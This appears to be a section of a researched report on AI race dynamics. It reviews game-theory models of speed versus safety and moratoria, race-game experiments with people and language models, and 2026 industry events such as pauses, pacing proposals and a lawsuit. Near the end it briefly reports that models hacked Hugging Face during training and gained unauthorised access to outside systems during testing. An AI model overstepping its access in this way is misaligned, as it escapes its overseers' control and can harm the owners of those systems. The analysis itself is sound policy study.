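*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that must divide their resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a company more likely to reach AGI first, and spending on safety makes doom less likely but slows the company down. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that each company races harder when it has more rivals.

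Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of companies above which companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. With fewer companies, each can expect to gain from achieving AGI. The reasoning resembles Tan's, since a company that drops out is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by the others. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Wioletta Dziuda explained that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

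Whether limits on computing power make AGI safer depends on whether the number of companies is above or below this critical number. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. But when there are few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limiting compute would therefore delay AGI in either case, but it could make AGI more dangerous in an industry below the critical number and would make it safer in one above it. To apply this to the three leading American companies, a government would need to know which side of the number they are on. That depends partly on how much an extra dollar of research improves safety, which is very hard to measure.

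Dziuda suggests policies that both reduce the number of competitors and support those that remain. The paper also finds that a cautious public project could help in some circumstances. But reducing the number of companies would concentrate power over AI, which Mark Zuckerberg considers the greater danger.

Mattias Polborn, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model in his *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player decides how far to restrain its own technology. Less restraint makes the technology more competitive, but the least restrained player determines the risk for everyone. A single developer would be fairly careful. Two competitors are the most reckless, and adding more makes all of them more cautious.

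The reason is that a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are many rivals. In Polborn's formula, the benefit of loosening restraints is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This fraction is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. But the players' losses from a catastrophe also change with the number of players, and his conclusion holds only if the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. If the gain is larger, three players can be more reckless than two under his condition.

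In both models, competition is more dangerous than a single developer, but the models differ on what happens after the second competitor arrives. In Polborn's model, the only downside of restraint is a weaker technology, whereas companies in the later paper have to move money and staff from speed to safety. Someone who wants to break up or merge the leading AI companies would need to know which model fits the industry better, and neither can provide that evidence.

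Polborn uses the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, at first thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending human life. He later agreed to proceed if the chance of such a catastrophe was below about three in a million. Polborn calls the idea that anyone could calculate such a small chance so precisely "pure fantasy". In his model, caution like Compton's does little good when a rival is bolder, because the rival has already exposed everyone to the risk and the cautious side only lowers its own chance of winning. If small advantages are decisive enough, all players abandon restraint, even when they care very little about winning.

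*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can lead companies to deploy AI too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But competition can also make a company wait so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments. Waiting has no such benefit in Tan's model, because when one country's AGI fails, nobody is left to learn from it. Waiting is therefore more attractive if the first serious failures are likely to be survivable.

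Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think their model helps explain why executives ask for regulation while spending billions on AI. A company that slows down alone gives its rivals a better chance of winning, but a rule for the whole industry reduces the pressure to keep up. Critics such as David Sacks suspect these executives of wanting rules that only large companies can afford. Both explanations predict that the leading companies will call for regulation, but only the model's explanation predicts that they will support rules that cost them as much as they cost smaller rivals.

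## Game models in which rivals hold back

Researchers have also used game models to study what would make self-interested rivals stop racing. They have varied how bad the catastrophe is, how much the loser gets, how well rivals can see each other's progress, and whether one rule binds them all. Some of these changes make restraint stable, but often only if each side expects the other to hold back.

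### How bad the catastrophe must be

In Abraham and colleagues' model for RAND, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to risk. One of them is certain to get AGI. The first to get it receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either has accelerated, both also lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AI, misuse and war. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half.

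A country gains by accelerating against a slower rival if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the rise in the country's chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and *x* is 25 percent. The expected gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × (100 − 20) = 20. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the cost is smaller than this gain and when it is larger.

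| What the two countries do | Cost of 10 | Cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 30 | 10 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the cost is 10 and a stag hunt when it is 30. At 30, a country that trusts its rival to hold back gets 60 by doing the same and only 50 by accelerating. But no cost is large enough to make a country hold back once its rival has accelerated, because it then bears the cost whatever it does, as in Tan's model.

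This last result depends on the assumption that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two might create more. If the loss were 30 when one country accelerated and 60 when both did, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 10 by holding back and 0 by accelerating too. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

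In the RAND model, making second place more attractive also makes restraint easier. Fear of losing has no such effect in the two-country game described earlier, from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In that game, nobody builds superintelligence under a joint pause, so a country deciding whether to break the pause weighs only the value of winning against the danger of disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the pause is stable once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 percent. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. But a government that expects somebody to win eventually, despite a pause, still has to worry about coming second.

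AGI may also take years to arrive, which gives countries time to punish each other for cheating. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, accelerating lowers a country's payoff by 10, and both countries will accelerate for good if either one does. Keeping to the baseline is worth 60. Before the 10 is subtracted, a country that breaks the agreement has a 10 percent chance of getting the full benefit of its head start, worth 80, and a 90 percent chance of ending up in a mutual race, worth 60. Its average payoff is 62 minus 10, or 52, so cheating leaves it worse off even though a single round of the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

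In this example, the threat of a race deters cheating whenever the cost exceeds 2, compared with 20 in a single round. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving each year, the cost must exceed 10. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI is far away. These figures leave out the income countries earn from AI before AGI arrives, which could favour either choice. They also assume that each country quickly finds out when the other cheats, and that accelerating changes who gets AGI but not when it arrives.

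*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, extends a series of games to include accumulating existential risks. Root concludes that such risks could create conditions for countries to cooperate against the spread of AGI.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve the interests of both countries in a race. Critics of a moratorium often say that no country would join because each would do better by racing. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

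In their model, a country gets 1 if it wins the race and its AI stays under control. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the *winner's advantage*. The loser therefore gets nothing when *W* is 1 and does as well as the winner when *W* is 0. If the winner's AI escapes control, both countries lose *C*. An AI built while racing has a 15 percent chance of escaping, and one built while pausing has none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

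A *contest function* turns a lead in capability into a chance of winning. If both countries make the same choice, one with a lead of Δ wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where σ measures uncertainty. With a small σ, even a slight lead is nearly decisive, and with a large one, the result is closer to a coin toss. Racing against a rival that pauses adds 0.15 to a country's lead, the same amount as the safety it gives up.

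Suppose the two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. A country that races alone wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82 percent, and its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

This falls below 0.5 when *C* exceeds about 1.6, meaning that losing control is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Neither country then gains by breaking a joint moratorium. But a mutual race also remains stable until *C* reaches about 8.9. Beyond that, each country prefers to pause even if its rival races, so a moratorium is the only stable outcome.

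The formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds for other cases:

| Case | A moratorium is stable when *C* exceeds | It is the only stable outcome when *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage reduced to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainty raised to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| One country leads by 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Uncertainty helps rivals hold back because cutting safety then raises a country's chance of winning by less. With σ at 0.2, a country that races alone wins only 68 percent of the time. The parameter σ measures how much the outcome of the race depends on luck. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one country always wins in their model.

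A lead of 0.2 gives the leader an 88 percent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. The leader has little to gain by racing, and once *C* exceeds about 1.4 it pauses whatever its rival does. The follower can raise its chances from 12 to 38 percent by racing against a leader that has paused, and does so until *C* reaches 3.6. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a country with a healthy lead has room to be careful, but the leader's caution may also tempt the follower to race.

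The threshold of 8.9 depends on treating a pause as development with full precautions. In the worked case, a country that pauses while its rival races still wins 18 percent of the time, and its AI is then certain to be safe. If the country stopped work instead, its rival would be certain to win, and a unilateral stop would not reduce the danger. No value of *C* would then make a country hold back against a rival determined to race.

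Roussel and colleagues also argue that a stable moratorium is becoming more likely because people now think losing control would be worse than they used to. They point to open letters from researchers, opinion polls, government safety institutes and the international summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. But much of this evidence shows that people think a disaster is more likely, not that they think it would be worse. The model fixes the likelihood at 15 percent and varies only how bad a disaster would be. A higher likelihood should also strengthen the case for a moratorium, but only if governments act on it, and President Trump has since played down the need to slow AI development.

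### Rivals who can change speed

A developer can also slow down without stopping. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe, but more slowly than the companies could advance at full speed. If either company goes above that level, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

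Suppose a company's profits grow by 20 percent a year from its own progress at full speed, and a rival at full speed takes away 10 points of that growth. Suppose also that safety advances at half the companies' full speed, and that the hazard above the safe level is constant. The companies' behaviour then depends on the size of that hazard:

- **Below 5 percent a year**, they race. Racing together gives each company profit growth of 10 percent a year, compared with 5 percent if both keep pace with safety, and the extra growth outweighs the danger.
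- **Between 5 and 10 percent**, both racing and pacing are stable. The companies would prefer to pace together, but a company whose rival always races would give up 10 points of growth by keeping to the safe pace alone.
- **Above 10 percent**, pacing is stable and an unconditional race is not. Even against a rival that always races, a company that is ahead can gain by spending a short time at the safe pace before it races again, because the danger it avoids matters more than the part of its lead that it loses.

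Even when the risk is high, the leader may prefer to keep racing if the companies start far above the safe level, because waiting for safety research to catch up would be long and dangerous. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive, partly because companies that keep pace with it give up less growth. The model counts only lost profits, so companies that also cared about harm to the public would be more willing to slow down.

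Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain when the hazard is in the middle range. If a company sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, the rival can secretly speed up and build a lead that it keeps even after the company finds out. In the example above, with future profits discounted at 15 percent a year, the companies can sustain pacing if the delay before they see each other's progress is at most about 4.7 years when the hazard is 7 percent a year, but only about a year when it is 5.5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on models before deployment.

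*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where neither would want to continue alone. They may race until disaster strikes if each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, or if each thinks its rival could be reckless enough never to stop.

A moderate improvement in monitoring can even make companies less likely to stop. When news arrives faster, a company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so it may wait instead of stopping first. If both companies wait, neither stops. To avoid this, monitoring has to be fast enough that a company that stops can expect its rival to follow almost immediately.

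### How far a common rule would slow three companies

Gan tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. The model follows three companies through the takeoff period, from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each company divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research always gets 5 percent. The company chooses how much to allocate to capability research, and customers get the rest.

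Each company's compute doubles every six months. Capability research also becomes more productive as AI improves, and by the end of the takeoff period the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. The hazard at any moment is

(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of having AI at its current level, and *k* is the danger of moving to stronger systems whose properties nobody yet knows. Both increase with capability. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows by about 0.086 a month. A year of safety research therefore cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

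Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also prolongs people's exposure to AI that is already dangerous. To weigh these effects, Gan adds up the hazard over the takeoff period. A total of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75 percent chance means a total of about 1.39. Gan then asks how much another month of delay must reduce this total before a company will accept the delay.

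Under a common rule that Gan sets to maximise the companies' joint payoff, the hurdle is 0.25 percent, so a month of delay must lower the total by 0.0025. This is what the companies lose by receiving their profits a month later. The rule doesn't change any company's chance of winning the market, because all three slow down together.

A company deciding for itself bears the full loss from its own delay but is responsible for only a third of the industry's hazard. Even if speed did not affect who won the market, the company's hurdle would be three times as high, or 0.75 percent. In a race, it loses another 2.5 percent because a month's delay also lowers its chance of winning. The hurdle then becomes 3 × (0.25 + 2.5), or about 8.3 percent.

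| | Hurdle for one more month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

After 69 months, each company has almost 2,900 times as much compute as at the start, so the 0.06 percent that the common rule leaves for capability research is more than the company's entire original stock. If the rule may delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than a year, it can reduce the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent at best.

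The 18 months and 75 percent are assumptions of the model. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research. At that strength, a company a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the market 55 percent of the time.

Gan also asks how much of the danger comes from competition for the market and how much from each company's neglect of the hazard it creates for the others. Removing the competition first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it when companies already take the full hazard into account closes only the last 39 percent. The two causes reinforce each other, because a company that ignores most of the danger is also more willing to speed up to win the market.

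### One company's restraint and open publication

If one company alone adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction from binding all three to the rule. A voluntary promise by all three to go slowly would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

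Requiring more safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe less than limiting speed does. If all three companies devote 25 percent of their compute to safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe under racing is still 54 percent, partly because the companies respond by racing harder. With the same share devoted to safety, a common rule on speed lowers the chance to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

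Open publication works much better in the model. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all three would advance together and none could win the market by going faster. Each company's research would also affect the danger from all three companies' AI, so no company could speed up while ignoring most of the extra danger. They would choose the same pace as under a common rule.

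This is much stronger than releasing an open model after it is finished, which still gives the developer a head start. Companies would be tempted to keep their best findings secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever was published. Gan's result is another reason for Plan A's policy of publishing research, but it does not address one critic's fear that published ideas would let others build dangerous AI with modest hardware.

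### What would overturn the result

Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The 75 percent, the 18 months and the three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. The post gives them "for the sake of example". It also supposes that government limits on each company's risk could reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would have the same effect, and uses this to estimate how productive safety research is.

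If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent and lengthens the takeoff period to roughly 48 months. The racing hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent. The contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap in risk, averaged over the two orders of removal, down from 65 percent in the main case. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, companies would spend more than half their compute on capability research even without a contest.

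Gan's method also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes companies settle on 50 percent. A common rule is no less useful in these cases. If the takeoff period is 9 or 12 months and the contest is as strong as in the main case, companies race at maximum speed, and their chance of catastrophe is 77 to 79 percent, compared with 8 to 10 percent under a common rule.

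The productivity of safety research matters more. If safety knowledge did not grow, delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous AI, and even a common rule would not slow development. But if safety research were only a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, a common rule would still reduce the chance of catastrophe from 89 to 7 percent.

But the model also assumes that safety research stays equally productive for almost six years. By the end of the slow takeoff period, safety knowledge has cut the hazard to about 0.3 percent of what it would otherwise be, compared with 21 percent after 18 months. People who think safety research requires studying advanced AI would expect slower gains in the early years. Kokotajlo, who wants to put vast numbers of AI systems to work on alignment, would expect much larger gains in the later months. On either view, a delay late in the takeoff period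 would be more valuable than one at the beginning.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from present alignment methods. If they are right, delay would be nearly useless in this model, but only because Gan assumes that the companies will eventually finish the takeoff period, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. It omits what the public would lose in a catastrophe and what it would lose by waiting longer for AI's benefits.

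### When the rival is another country

A common rule for three American companies would not bind a foreign competitor. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country that starts six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it makes much of its progress by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap narrows. But if the follower keeps racing, some rules that lower the leader's own risk raise the risk for the world as a whole, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

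The two countries can do better by pausing together, although a mutual race is also stable. If they pause, each has to monitor the other for secret progress. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. With less time to respond, the countries have to spend more on monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

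If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth making. Joint safety research that each country can verify would extend it to 25.5 months at the original cost. These figures depend on assumed national payoffs and an illustrative takeoff model. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, so if figures like these are right, it would need much cheaper monitoring or a much faster response to cheating.

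## How people and AI companies behave under competition

The game models assume that each rival pursues its own advantage, but real people and companies may behave differently. In 2026, researchers had people and language models play a simulated AI race for points. The leading AI companies had to make real choices between speed and safety.

### People in a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes an online version of the race in *To regulate or not*, which Han had co-written. The Future of Life Institute partly funded the work. The experimenters recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished.

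Each participant ran an imaginary company that raced against another participant's. In every round, both simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose safe development, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe, it earned 2.4 and its rival 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further when the race ended won 100 points, worth £2, or the two shared the prize if they tied.

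Unsafe steps exposed the winner to a setback that would wipe out all its earnings. A company that was always unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group, and one that was unsafe half the time faced half of that. The loser faced no risk. Under these rules, a participant could expect roughly the following points from a race of nine rounds, the average length:

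| Choices in the race | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, rival always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe, rival always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe, rival always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Always playing unsafe against a rival who played safe was a poor bet at the two higher risk levels. But a single unsafe step against that rival won the whole prize with little danger, so even a cautious person had a reason to take one.

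After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had wrongly predicted in advance that people would choose more safely at 90 percent than at 60. They had also expected people's willingness to take risks, which they measured with a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

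The finding in the paper's title came from an exploratory analysis and is weaker than it sounds. After a round in which both companies had been safe, a participant's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 34 percent higher for each step they were behind. Someone with a 50 percent chance of being unsafe when level would have a 57 percent chance when one step behind. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when participants' first choices are excluded. Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to make another.

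The rival's last move mattered more. When a participant had chosen the safe option and the rival the unsafe one, the odds that the participant would choose unsafe next were about 83 percent higher than when both had chosen safe, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. This pattern held in every version of the main analysis.

The experiment cannot show that competition makes people act less safely, because every participant had a rival. A test of that would need some participants to develop alone, or to earn the same amount whoever finished first. A setback also hurt only the company that took the risk, as in the main version of Han and colleagues' model.

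### Language models in the same game

Both experimenters also worked on *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), an August study in which seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played the same game against a copy of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people acted unsafely 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

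People varied much more than any single model did. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar races, and it found eleven patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Some models also reacted far more sharply to risk than people did. Claude Opus 5 acted unsafely in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was low and in almost none when it was high.

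The models were very sensitive to instructions. When the prompt described a company's executive as risk-seeking rather than risk-averse, unsafe play rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a government or company took advice from such a model during a real race, whoever wrote its instructions might largely decide what it recommended.

A model can also make plausible moves without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues quizzed a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. They did not quiz the other models, which may do better.

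In small trials with more players, adding rivals had no consistent effect on safety. GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 16 percent of the time in races of three, 27 percent in races of four and 22 percent in races of five. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that more competitors usually mean less safety, but these trials are a poor test of that prediction because the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

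### War games

Role-playing exercises put people in more complex situations than a choice between two buttons. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams lead governments and AI companies through an imagined future. The facilitators found that races tended to destabilise that future. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them last. Weak cybersecurity or a sudden crisis could disrupt everyone's plans.

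War games can uncover moves that a mathematician would not have put in a model, and they can give officials a sense of how little time they might have. They are much less useful for estimating how likely a disaster is. The designers decide beforehand how dangerous the AI is and how much risk a team takes by rushing, so a catastrophe in the game partly reflects their assumptions. Players lose nothing real, and sessions differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of competition. In Rivera and colleagues' experiment, language models tended towards nuclear escalation, but their behaviour may also depend on how the researchers described the situation.

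### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies risk far more than £2, and their actions are better evidence than a game. Their statements are less informative, because a company gives up little by warning about racing. It is more telling if a company drops a safeguard to keep pace with rivals, or gives up speed, sales or capability to be safer. The same test applies whether or not a company has a reputation for caution.

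Anthropic had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts. The company's reasoning was about what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place and others did not.

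Anthropic's decision to drop the promise is direct evidence that competition weakened a commitment, because the company pointed to what other developers might do. It is weaker evidence that competition made Anthropic's models more dangerous, because the company had not yet had to keep the promise and could drop it without changing how it trains models. But the promise would have mattered most in the situation that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping it.

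Competitors had left themselves similar room to weaken their safety commitments. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it did not add much to the overall risk. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI has since begun to rewrite its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

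A company with such a clause resembles the conditional player in Han's models, who acts safely until a rival stops doing so. The clause can encourage restraint, because a rival can't expect to be the only company cutting corners. But this works only if companies can judge accurately what their rivals are doing. If one wrongly believes that a competitor has dropped a safeguard and drops its own, the competitor has a real reason to do the same.

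### Restraint that cost something

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the model had found and exploited flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The limited release of Mythos Preview presumably cost Anthropic some sales and gave defenders about two months to prepare, but it did not delay the development of stronger models.

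The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some capability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. Moonshot then published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. That allows people with enough skill and data to try to train the missing abilities back in.

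OpenAI went further by interrupting training. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case under stricter controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which used about a fifth as much computing power as the systems it monitored.

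The pause came after a failure, and OpenAI had already promised part of it. Its framework committed it to pause development of any system that reached a "critical" level of danger until it had better controls (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused much of the work on Astra but let some training continue under the strictest controls. By September 11, it had launched GPT-6 Astra (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

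That August, days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said it would not need a pause for its most capable models as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after the company accidentally left them connected to the internet. Unlike many participants in the race game, neither company simply copied its rival.

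Competition for staff may have pushed OpenAI towards caution. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. In most game-theory models, companies compete only to finish first. Real companies also compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom will not work for a company they consider reckless.

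### From a petition to Amodei's proposal

While individual companies were deciding what to hold back, their leaders and employees began to call for a slowdown that would bind everyone. In January, Amodei had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on. On June 4, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause and revealed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine, saw "zero chance" of a slowdown and said Elon Musk would never slow down.

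On July 28, a week after OpenAI revealed the hacking incident, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause.

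According to the statement, no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". This testimony is useful because it comes from people who make the decisions that the game models are meant to predict, but it is also convenient for them, since it moves responsibility from each company to their shared situation. OpenAI's two-week pause soon showed that a company could stop some of its work without waiting for the others.

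Pressure for an agreement grew in September. In a September 4 letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing. A few days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

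On September 12, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a slower pace. He wrote that preventing risks was no longer enough by itself and that capabilities had to advance slowly enough for prevention to keep up. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed in social media posts. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that nine hours passed between the first endorsement and the last.

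ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out the proposal, which asks progressively more of companies and governments:

- **Each company** would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, with desks, badges and laptops, so that they could watch its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.
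- **Leading companies in democracies** would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
- **Democracies and their adversaries** would begin by banning plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder step would be an agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. Hardest of all would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

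Amodei argued that a country going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little strategic advantage and could become much safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can gain from a short spell at a safe pace if the danger is high enough, which supports part of his argument. But only the evaluators' access came with an immediate commitment, and while evaluators can check whether a company follows its own safety rules, they do not limit how fast it trains new models.

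### Rejection, a lawsuit and an accord

Trump dismissed the call for a slowdown the next day. That left the companies to coordinate among themselves, which was legally risky because antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman thought safety work didn't have to wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers considered the leaders' public support for a slowdown to be an illegal agreement in itself.

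The lawsuit shows why companies may find it harder to adopt a common rule than the game models imply. In Gan's model, three companies do much better under a shared limit on pace than when each sets its own. But companies that negotiated such a limit privately would invite this kind of claim. A limit set by law would avoid much of the problem, but a government would have to be willing to impose it.

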